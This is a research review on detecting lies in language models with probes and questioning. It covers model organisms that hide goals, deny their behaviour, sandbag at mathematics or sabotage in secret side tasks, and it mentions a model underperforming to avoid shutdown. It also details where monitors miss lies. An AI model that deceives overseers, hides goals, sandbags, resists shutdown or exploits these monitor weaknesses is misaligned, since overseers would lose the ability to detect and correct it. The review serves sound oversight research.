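Parulekar and Liu's method was generally the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, so an overseer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it. Parulekar and Liu stress that their estimates are not safety guarantees, partly because the activations their method finds may not correspond to any real text.

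In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. They pushed a model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, collected its answers, and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples.

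The results also show that a single sample can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, in the most likely way, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 tries at each request, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of them. Rewording a request could also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability rose from less than one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on another model to recognise harmful answers, which sometimes makes mistakes.

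Jones and colleagues instead use a sample of test requests to predict the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour among many more requests. They measure the probability that each test request produces the behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities using *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000. Under their formula, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests increases tenfold, here by a third, so the highest probability should be about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, among 10,000 requests and about 1.7% among 100,000.

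Forecasts based on 900 requests for dangerous information predicted the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the misuse tests, forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time. The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so they don't account for users who change their approach.

### From rare outputs to readout errors

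None of these four papers tests its method on the errors of a readout, and the methods would need some adaptation for that. Another model can usually recognise instructions for making a poison, but a missed lie is harder to recognise because the answer looks honest and the readout has not flagged it. For now, researchers would have to use model organisms or questions whose answers they know, and doubtful labels would distort the estimates.

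Importance sampling is further complicated because pushing a model's activations to make it lie more often also changes the activations that the probe reads. The researcher would have to save the text of each lie, run it through the unmodified model, and apply the probe to the activations from that second run. To reduce the amount of testing needed, the push would also have to make missed lies more common, not just lies that the probe catches easily. If the original model tells some kind of lie that the modified model almost never tells, the estimate will usually be too low, and the researcher won't be able to detect the error from the sample.

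A probe gives each lie a score, so a researcher could study how quickly lies become scarcer towards the low end of the scale and extrapolate to estimate how many fall below the threshold. This works only if the missed lies are extreme examples of the ones in the sample. In the earlier example, where 990 lies scored above every honest answer and 10 scored below, a sample that happened to contain only the 990 would contain no evidence of the other 10.

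The accuracy of the estimate also matters. If a forecast of a 0.1% miss rate is only accurate to within a factor of ten, the true rate could be 1%, and the developer in the release example would face ten times the risk they had agreed to accept. Researchers could test the accuracy of such estimates using Wu and Hilton's approach. They would take a model organism that can produce millions of varied, labelled lies, measure a probe's miss rate by brute force, and check whether an estimate from a few thousand of those lies comes close.

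## How well do present readouts work on new kinds of case and on new models?

Readouts can be almost perfect on the kinds of lie that appear in their training data. On other kinds, published results range from worse than guessing to nearly perfect, so an overseer needs to know why they vary.

Early results were encouraging. Mallen and colleagues used the models that answered correctly for "Alice" and made errors for "Bob". They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Across their datasets, a probe trained to follow Bob's errors had an average AUROC of 0.53 for the correct answers, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best method closed 75% of that gap, reaching about 0.79. It closed 89% when the difficulty did not change. But each probe covered only one subject, and Bob's errors followed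 a simple rule, such as adding one to the first digit of a sum. Later studies varied the lies much more.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. Its seven datasets cover different kinds of lie. In some, the model receives an instruction to deceive. In another, the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests, the benchmark's standard probes did little better than guessing on most of the datasets. On the denials of knowledge, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, which means that when it compared a lie with an honest answer, it rated the honest answer as more likely to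 be the lie 88% of the time.

A detector can also score well on those denials by recognizing their wording alone. Of Llama's 139 lies in the dataset, 125 deny knowing something, so a rule that flags every "I don't know" would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They looked for a direction in the activations that separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can, when each question is followed by the same denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The activations of at least some models therefore evidently contain some information about whether the model knows an answer. But when the researchers allowed false alarms on 1%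 of the honest answers in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used the same collection to study how an outside auditor would benefit from more data. They trained small neural networks on cases where the model was instructed to lie about a simple fact. With all the available data and access to several layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of these lies but only 0.67 on other kinds. With more training data, scores on the familiar kind of lie kept rising, but scores on the others held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then tended to fall slightly. This suggests that the networks learned details specific to one kind of lie from the extra examples.

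Their worst results came from a dataset where the user states a harmful purpose and the model deliberately picks a wrong answer. The AUROC on this dataset was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. But Cooney and colleagues found mislabelled cases in the harm-pressure part of Liars' Bench, so wrong labels may explain some of the failure.

A probe might do better if its training resembled the lies it will meet. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, covering behaviours such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by having it process the same factual statements under both instructions, and they left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn the intention rather than the fact. The table gives AUROCs on three of their ten test datasets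 and the average over all ten:

| Test | Generic instructions | Best-matching instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to convince someone of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The researchers chose the best match for each dataset after seeing the results, which inflates the scores in the right-hand column. The best single probe for all ten datasets averaged 0.721. But probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect nearly all of these lies, but a probe trained on one kind of lie does not learn the pattern that identifies another.

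Models fine-tuned to report their own lies also do poorly on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled answers in 12 settings where models lie without much prompting, for example by playing chess badly when a strong rating would get them shut down, or by agreeing with a mistaken user. They used half of the kinds of lie to fine-tune Gemma 3 models to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" The AUROC on those kinds rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model with no such training. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help.

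Readouts did carry over to new cases that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. Training on one set of false claims of inability, about tasks with ASCII characters, helped to detect deliberately bad chess, but training on lies about facts did not help with role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a model may be unable to tell why it gave an answer. In one setting, examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option, and it then picks a starred wrong option and justifies it without mentioning the star. If the model has no access to the real cause, no amount of training could make it report that cause. Second, some labelled lies may be reflexes, such as changing an answer because the user seemed to disagree. Third, a model playing a company's spokesperson may, within the role, believe what it says. The last two explanations imply that some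 of the labels are wrong, and about a quarter of the labels changed when the researchers had GPT-5 review them with full information.

More hopefully, a larger model in the same study, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. Models were better at judging a transcript as if another AI had written it than at answering for themselves. But some transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, which any careful reader would notice. These scores may therefore overstate how well questioning would work on a model whose secret appears nowhere in the text.

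### Lies that come from training

Most of the lies in these studies come from an instruction or pressure in the conversation, but a developer worried about a hidden goal fears lies that come from the model's training. Cooney and colleagues compared the two kinds directly.

To study lies that come from an instruction, the researchers took trivia questions that each model could answer and added one of 64 instructions to be honest or one of 64 that led it to lie. To study lies that come from training, they built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type invents academic citations when asked about AI safety, another assumes that the user is a woman, and a third deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. To make each organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's answers, and fine-tuned the model on those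 answers with the prompt removed. The organism denies the behaviour when asked about it. The researchers kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the denial was false.

They trained each detector afresh for each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The figures are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
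|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The threshold accounts for part of the fall. The probe on the reply still ranked three-quarters of the pairs correctly, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, almost at chance. If it flagged 1% of honest answers, it would have caught only about 5% of the lies.

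In a further test, the researchers gave ordinary models the system prompt about the user's gender, so that they told the same lies without fine-tuning. Both the probe on the reply and the unrelated questions still did badly, which suggests that they fail on this kind of lie whether or not fine-tuning produced it. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the fine-tuned models.

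A fourth detector, an outside model that reads the model organism's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected the lies by reading that same reasoning.

Other evidence confirms that a detector's success on instructed lies is a poor guide to its success on other lies. In the experiments that trained models on labels from a lie detector, Hollinsworth and colleagues separated the deceptive answers that models gave on instruction from those they gave unprompted. Neither set involved a hidden goal, and the same detectors had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on the instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on the unprompted deception.

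### Probes trained on 163,016 transcripts

*Telling FIBS*, which appeared a few months after the study by Cooney and colleagues, reports much better results on most of the same model organisms. FIBS, the name of the paper's training data, stands for "Falsehoods in Broad Settings".

About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer can be honest or deceptive and the reply true or false, in any combination. Admitting to an earlier lie counts as honest, and denying it counts as a lie. A probe therefore can't succeed on these transcripts just by detecting dishonesty somewhere in the conversation, because it has to relate the final "Yes" or "No" to what came before. Another 18% of the transcripts contain lies that models wrote themselves, in deception games, under pressure or while playing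 a disreputable character. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that under 1% of the labels are wrong.

When they use a probe, they often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and write both possible answers for the model. They then compute:

contrast = score after "Yes" − score after "No"

The contrast should be high if the model has just lied, because "Yes" is then false and "No" is true, and low if it has been honest. Anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual subject, cancels out.

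The hidden-goal test used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers asked each organism whether it had a particular goal, either its real one or one it did not have, and measured how well the readout separated false denials from honest ones. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that assume the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics.

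The score of 0.997 came from a model organism the researchers built, which steers business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company called Bird Labs. The probe caught 94% of this model's false denials, with 2% false alarms. In the comparison described earlier, between this model's denials and identical honest ones from another model, it caught the same share with 3% false alarms.

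These probes also did well in other settings. On the political questions that Casademunt and colleagues used, their AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest, although the researchers kept only answers that a judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. When agents had secret side tasks, the best probes flagged more of the sabotage than monitors that read the agents' actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than Kimi K3, a strong open model used as a monitor.

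The most serious limitation appeared with the Bird Labs organism, whose goal is active only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. When the prompt described a free customer, the model still denied having the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials, the same as its false-alarm rate on honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in its free-customer role, which would make the denials sincere and the probe correct. But a developer who questioned the model only as a free customer would learn nothing about what it does for businesses, so asking in the right context is as important as having a good probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that ambitious audits before release must wait until researchers better understand how models switch roles.

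They explain the mathematics organism in a similar way. The AUROC for this organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of it underperforming, which is consistent with the model being unaware of the habit when merely asked about it. Cooney and colleagues found that this type of organism mentioned its underperformance in its reasoning on 94% of new mathematics questions. A model could be aware of a habit while doing mathematics but not while discussing it, and an overseer who asks only direct questions would then miss the habit.

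### Why do the two studies disagree?

Cooney and colleagues' results look worse than those in *Telling FIBS* partly because the two studies use different metrics. Cooney and colleagues' low figures are mostly balanced accuracies at a threshold set on ordinary requests, while *Telling FIBS* mainly reports AUROCs. The better probes in Cooney and colleagues' study have an AUROC of 0.75, compared with a median of 0.908 in *Telling FIBS*. That is still a large difference, although the 0.75 also covers organisms built on a second Qwen model.

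The obvious explanation is the training data. Cooney and colleagues trained one probe on short factual statements and the other on questions about which country a city is in, and neither resembles a denial of a hidden goal. The main *Telling FIBS* probe was trained on far more varied lies. It also combines several tokens and six layers, whereas the earlier probes used one layer.

But another result in *Telling FIBS* casts doubt on whether data and design explain most of the gap. As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured, without a probe, how much more likely the model was to answer that it had lied than that it had not. This baseline needs no training, and its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, slightly above the probe's. Asking a suitable question and comparing the two possible answers may therefore account for much of the improvement. Cooney and colleagues also asked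 "Did you lie?", but their probe read only the activations at the answer the model gave.

An inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers could take the probes from the earlier study, apply the contrast formula to the later study's transcripts, and then replace the training data and the design one at a time. If the contrast alone raised the AUROC from 0.75 to about 0.9, other developers could get most of the benefit without a large dataset.

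The threshold remains a problem for both studies. *Telling FIBS* reports thresholds that give 2% false alarms on each organism's own honest denials, which match the test much more closely than ordinary requests do. An overseer could probably do the same by asking a model about goals that nobody would have given it and treating its denials as honest.

### Better examples, and very few of them

Even a few of the right training examples can make a large difference. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* shows this with 8,916 answers from three models. In half of the answers, the model played someone who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

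Most of the eight older probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But they could have achieved this by recognising an instruction to play a role, which came before every false answer and none of the true ones. When true and false answers followed the same instruction, the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and that of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

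Part of the reason is that many probes respond to whether an answer follows the instructions. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the bracket rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. Seven of the eight probes ranked the false answers as more truthful. The exception was a probe whose scores were reversed on the original role-play test.

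*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* also offers a remedy. It trains a new probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols, plus questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer. In those questions, the false answer is both obedient and likely, so the probe cannot use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth. The probe had an AUROC of 0.976 when the role was the same for both answers, and it never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models. This strongly supports choosing examples that separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it, but the researchers chose theirs after identifying these particular confusions. On Gemma 4, the older "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for confusions almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the role-play answers, so there must be other confusions they have not found.

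A developer may have caught only a few real lies to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this case using Llama 3.3 70B's answers to questions from the MASK honesty test. With one to ten dishonest answers, training on those and 340 honest ones worked better than training on equal numbers of each. For the best five kinds of probe, the extra honest answers raised the AUROC by 0.055 on average, and the share of lies caught at 1% false alarms by 3.4 percentage points. With 50 or more dishonest answers, the advantage in AUROC nearly disappeared.

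In a second task, detecting spam, they also had a model write variations on the few positive examples. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as finding twice as many real ones, but using ten or twenty times as many made the probe worse, probably because it began to learn the style of the model that wrote them. When they trained probes on spam emails and tested them on text messages, the extra harmless examples helped little or made the probes worse. Their method therefore helps a developer who has caught a few lies find more of the same kind, but it does little to find kinds nobody has caught.

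### How far from a 0.1% miss rate?

The release example earlier required a miss rate of about 0.1% with 3% false alarms. Most of these studies report AUROCs instead, and converting one into the other requires an assumption. If the scores of lies and honest answers both follow bell curves of the same width, the conversion is:

| AUROC | Where it comes from | Misses at 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
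| 0.75 | Better probes of Cooney and colleagues on trained lies | 82% |
| 0.908 | Median hidden-goal result in *Telling FIBS* | 50% |
| 0.995 | Identical denials from two models in *Telling FIBS* | 3.9% |
| 0.9998 | What the release example requires | 0.1% |

Assuming that the scores follow a bell curve probably underestimates the miss rate. On the identical denials, the measured miss rate was 6%, higher than a bell curve would predict, because more of the lies had unusually low scores.

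Even the best result therefore falls short of what the example requires by a factor of 60, and a typical one by a factor of several hundred. The best detector in *The Geometry of Lies* missed at least 53% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. If it flagged nothing, a 1% suspicion would fall only to about 1 in 190, rather than the required 1 in 100,000.

Present methods can be good enough for a less demanding decision. A developer who starts with a 1% suspicion and accepts a remaining risk of 1 in 1,000 can tolerate a miss rate of up to 9.6%, so the 6% measured on the Bird Labs denials would be low enough. But it is hard to know whether a real hidden goal would resemble the Bird Labs goal in its business role, where the probe missed 6%, or in its free-customer role, where it missed 98%. This uncertainty matters far more than the difference between miss rates of 6% and 0.1%.

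### Do stronger models make lies easier to detect?

Detection might improve by itself as models become more capable, if stronger models represent truth and falsehood more clearly. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and compared each detector's balanced accuracy with the models' scores on an index of general capability. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

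*Telling FIBS* found a similar pattern for agents with secret side tasks. Every probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family than on larger ones. On Kimi K3, the largest model tested, the more complex probes reached 0.98 and a simple linear probe reached 0.89, so using a more complex readout may also help more on stronger models. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger models tended to need fewer examples, but only for spam.

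These trends are encouraging but have gaps. The 31-model comparison tested only lies the models were instructed to tell. In the experiments on spontaneous deception, a detector trained on the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.61 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.72 for one with 70 billion. A detector trained on other text did about equally well on both, at 0.54 and 0.53. The direction that Al Zami and colleagues derived from role-play worked on three models but failed on a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, so size alone does not ensure success.

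The trend would also have to continue much further. After extensive tuning, the best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models in the comparison, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If its false alarm rate were 1%, it would miss 17% of the lies the model had been told to tell.

Each model also had its own newly trained probe, so the trend indicates how well a developer could do by training a new probe for a stronger model. It is not evidence that a probe trained on an older model would work on a newer one.

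### When an update changes the model

Developers often change a model after building a probe for it. They may fine-tune it, or *quantize* it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how such updates affect probes that are not retrained. The experiments used two small models, 12 updates and probes for four properties, which included harmful requests and private information but not lying.

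Quantization lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. The property being read also made a large difference, with drops that large in 57% of tests for private information but only 8% for whether a request should be refused.

In most cases the information was still there but had moved. Duan could recover most of the lost accuracy by training a new probe on the updated model. Another repair took less work and needed no labels. Duan ran the same texts through both versions of the model, fitted a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and kept using the old probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair.

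Lie detectors may be harder to repair. Cooney and colleagues trained a new "Did you lie?" probe for each model organism, but the probes still did worse on the organisms than on an ordinary model following the same instructions. Fine-tuning a model to hide something could change more than the position of the signal.

Even when the AUROC is stable, the threshold may no longer be right. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined 16 public updates to open models, such as the step from a base model to a chat model. For each, they trained a probe to detect harmful requests, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied both unchanged to the updated model. In two of the updates, the effects went in opposite directions:

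| Update | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | about 1% → under 0.1% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

AUROC does not reflect these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, with 1% of them above the threshold. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, 15% of them will be above the threshold. The scores of harmful requests rise by the same amount, so the order and the AUROC stay the same. If the scores fall instead, the probe raises fewer false alarms, which an overseer might welcome, but it also misses many more harmful requests.

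Shire and Kim ran 18 tests, including repeat tests of two updates on a second dataset. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and every probe would have met Duan's criteria. Large increases in false alarms were much more common in the first group of updates, mostly from base models to chat models, than among later adjustments to chat models. But the researchers also formatted the text differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

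The developer can easily restore the false-alarm rate by running 1,000 stored harmless requests through the updated model and moving the threshold until 1% of them raise an alarm. On the nine tests in the first group, this brought the average rate to within about 2% of its target. This step is still needed after Duan's repair for activations. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of that repair left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 every time.

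Moving the threshold does not restore the miss rate. After the first Mistral update in the table, the readout caught 35.1% of harmful requests at the corrected threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. Detecting such a loss requires labelled harmful requests, which are easy to keep and reuse because a request is harmful whichever model receives it. Lies are harder to reuse because an update can change what a model believes, so a statement that was a lie from the old version may be an honest mistake from the new one. A developer who had shown a miss rate of 0.1% with 3,000 independent lies would have to check after each such update that they were still lies.

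## How can error be estimated, and a tolerance set, when nobody knows the right answers?

To measure a miss rate, researchers need statements they already know are lies. These are hard to collect even when the facts are public, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. When an overseer asks whether a model has a dangerous goal, there may be no independent way to check either the goal or what the model believes about it. The overseer then has to estimate the error rate from questions with known answers and decide how far to trust that estimate on questions without them.

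### When is a false statement a lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the shortage of clear examples is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception. They are most concerned with *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why an apparent example may not qualify.

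The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing what the target seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

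The same question arises for a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It may have planned this or picked up a habit of wording, and nobody can tell which from the summaries alone.

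Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that knows it is writing fiction is not lying. In one prompt from the MASK honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions in which the agent snaps to attention, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All but one rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher, though these questions may themselves have made the model suspicious.

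A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. They did not see this effect when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini normally gives its real name may therefore be mislabelling a sincere statement.

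People usually infer what someone believes from what that person does and wants. The same method can be used with animals, whose wants are easy to guess. All three problems arise because it is harder to apply to a language model. The model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and a model that only chats takes no actions that could contradict its words.

### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds and conclude that most are useful but none is enough.

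Researchers can look for *known falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and Hollinsworth and colleagues chose them as the target for their probes. But labeling a statement as a known falsehood still depends on what the model believes, so role-play and prompts that change the model's beliefs raise the same doubts as before.

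The model's written reasoning can settle many labels, because a written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception. However, if labels are based only on this evidence, lies are labeled honest whenever the model did not write down its plan. A readout that scores well on such labels may be responding to the talk of deception in the text, and would then fail on a model that left its plan unwritten.

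A third approach is to train a belief into a model, for example with invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. This sometimes works, but less often for implausible claims, so the researcher still has to check whether the model believes the claim. This is harder if the researcher has also trained the model to hide the belief.

Researchers can instead study agents that do real tasks, since an agent's actions may contradict its reports. But behaviour in these tasks has more possible explanations, and today's models may not deceive strategically in them at all.

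The last option is to hope that readouts trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could currently show that this had worked, and a developer would want to know that it had before delaying a release because of an alarm. They do not claim that the approach will fail.

### Proving a belief is already lie detection

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a belief, and these doubts affect some more than others. *Contextual evidence* is the least affected. If a tool's output in the conversation shows that a program failed and the model reports that it succeeded, any competent model would know the report is false. But anyone who reads the whole transcript can catch such a lie, so overseers need a readout least in these cases.

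*Neutral elicitation* removes the pressure to lie and changes nothing else. In one experiment, researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and counted a switch as deceptive. The switch may well have been deceptive, but the hint could also have served as evidence that changed the model's belief.

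*Training-instilled belief* applies when a model could not have done well on its training data without learning the fact in question. This is hard to show, because a model can often learn which answers to give without learning the belief that would explain them.

Cooney and colleagues describe a more basic problem. Testing a lie detector requires first showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues found their test lies by reading the models' reasoning, so their tests exclude lies that left no trace in it. They also raise the possibility that lies one method can detect are easier for other methods to detect. If so, detectors will miss a larger share of other lies than they miss in tests.

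Many earlier tests did not meet even this limited standard. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with published weights and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The developers of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose).

A better check is whether a belief affects behaviour outside the model's training data. A model that thinks its user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates "I was very pleased" into French on the user's behalf. One older organism, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user in 23% of such tests. On average, the new organisms assumed the gender they were trained to believe in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. Even a firm belief would not produce 100%,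 because a good answer can sometimes avoid indicating gender.

Uncertain labels also make failures hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did poorly on the organism that underperforms at mathematics. They blame the label, and they may be right. But researchers who question labels only when their readout fails will tend to overestimate its accuracy. They should apply the same checks to a sample of the labels that the readout matched.

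### Wrong labels limit what a test can show

Suppose a readout disagrees with the labels on a share e of test cases, and a share ν (nu) of the labels are wrong. For yes/no labels, the readout's true error rate then lies between two limits:

|e − ν| ≤ true error rate ≤ e + ν

If the readout agrees with every label, its measured error e is zero but its true error rate is ν, because it has reproduced all the labeller's mistakes. A perfect readout would have a measured error of ν. An overseer who sees only the score therefore cannot tell how much of the measured error comes from the readout.

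The *Telling FIBS* training data has unusually clean labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 judge fresh random samples from each of the 28 sources, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. If 0.74% of 3,000 test cases labeled as lies were really honest, a perfect readout would appear to miss about 22 lies. Its apparent miss rate would be more than seven times the 0.1% in the strictest release example.

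The true label error rate may also be higher, because the judge was another language model and the estimate leaves out its mistakes. These labels were comparatively easy, since nearly all of them depend on the conversation's contents or on well-known facts. Labels about hidden goals are likely to be less accurate.

Hopkins and colleagues had much more trouble labelling the lies they drew out of models with pressure, role-play and misleading hints. At first they labelled an answer a lie if, for example, it changed after the user expressed an opinion. This rule counted some random changes as deliberate flattery. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, it changed about a quarter of them overall, but 46% in a setting that tested whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message.

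Nobody knows how many of the revised labels are still wrong. The researchers compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of one human annotator on five to ten examples from each of seven categories, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%. Even if the two agreed on all ten examples from a category, they could still disagree on up to 26% of the cases in that category, at 95% confidence.

Researchers can get cleaner labels by dropping the doubtful cases, as several of the studies on political questions and hidden goals did. The resulting error rate applies only to clear cases, and a model trying to deceive its overseers has an incentive to produce unclear ones.

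### Methods that need no labels can fail silently

Since good labels are scarce, some researchers have tried to do without them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on Llama 3.1 models, including the search by Burns and colleagues for a direction that gives consistent answers to "Yes" and "No". They also tested *easy-to-hard* probes, which learn from labelled easy questions in the hope that they will also work on hard ones. The easy questions here were about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers scored the methods against known right answers, but made the tasks difficult in three ways that standard test sets usually aren't.

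Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each, and added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to the chosen solution, and within 2 when they changed its tense. They suggest that the methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, whether or not that is truth, and that somebody's agreement is more prominent than punctuation.

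The same failure occurred with natural text. Each statement from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, every method but one still gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The exception was a method that combines many directions in the activations. An overseer without the fact-checkers' ratings might have mistaken the other methods' answers for judgements of truth.

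The second difficulty was *unbalanced data*. An overseer looking for sabotage will have mostly harmless examples to learn from, so the researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. At 99% and 100%, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but 0.67 on the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' blog post on the study, notes that performance was low even with balanced data, because features such as the length of an answer stood out more than safety.

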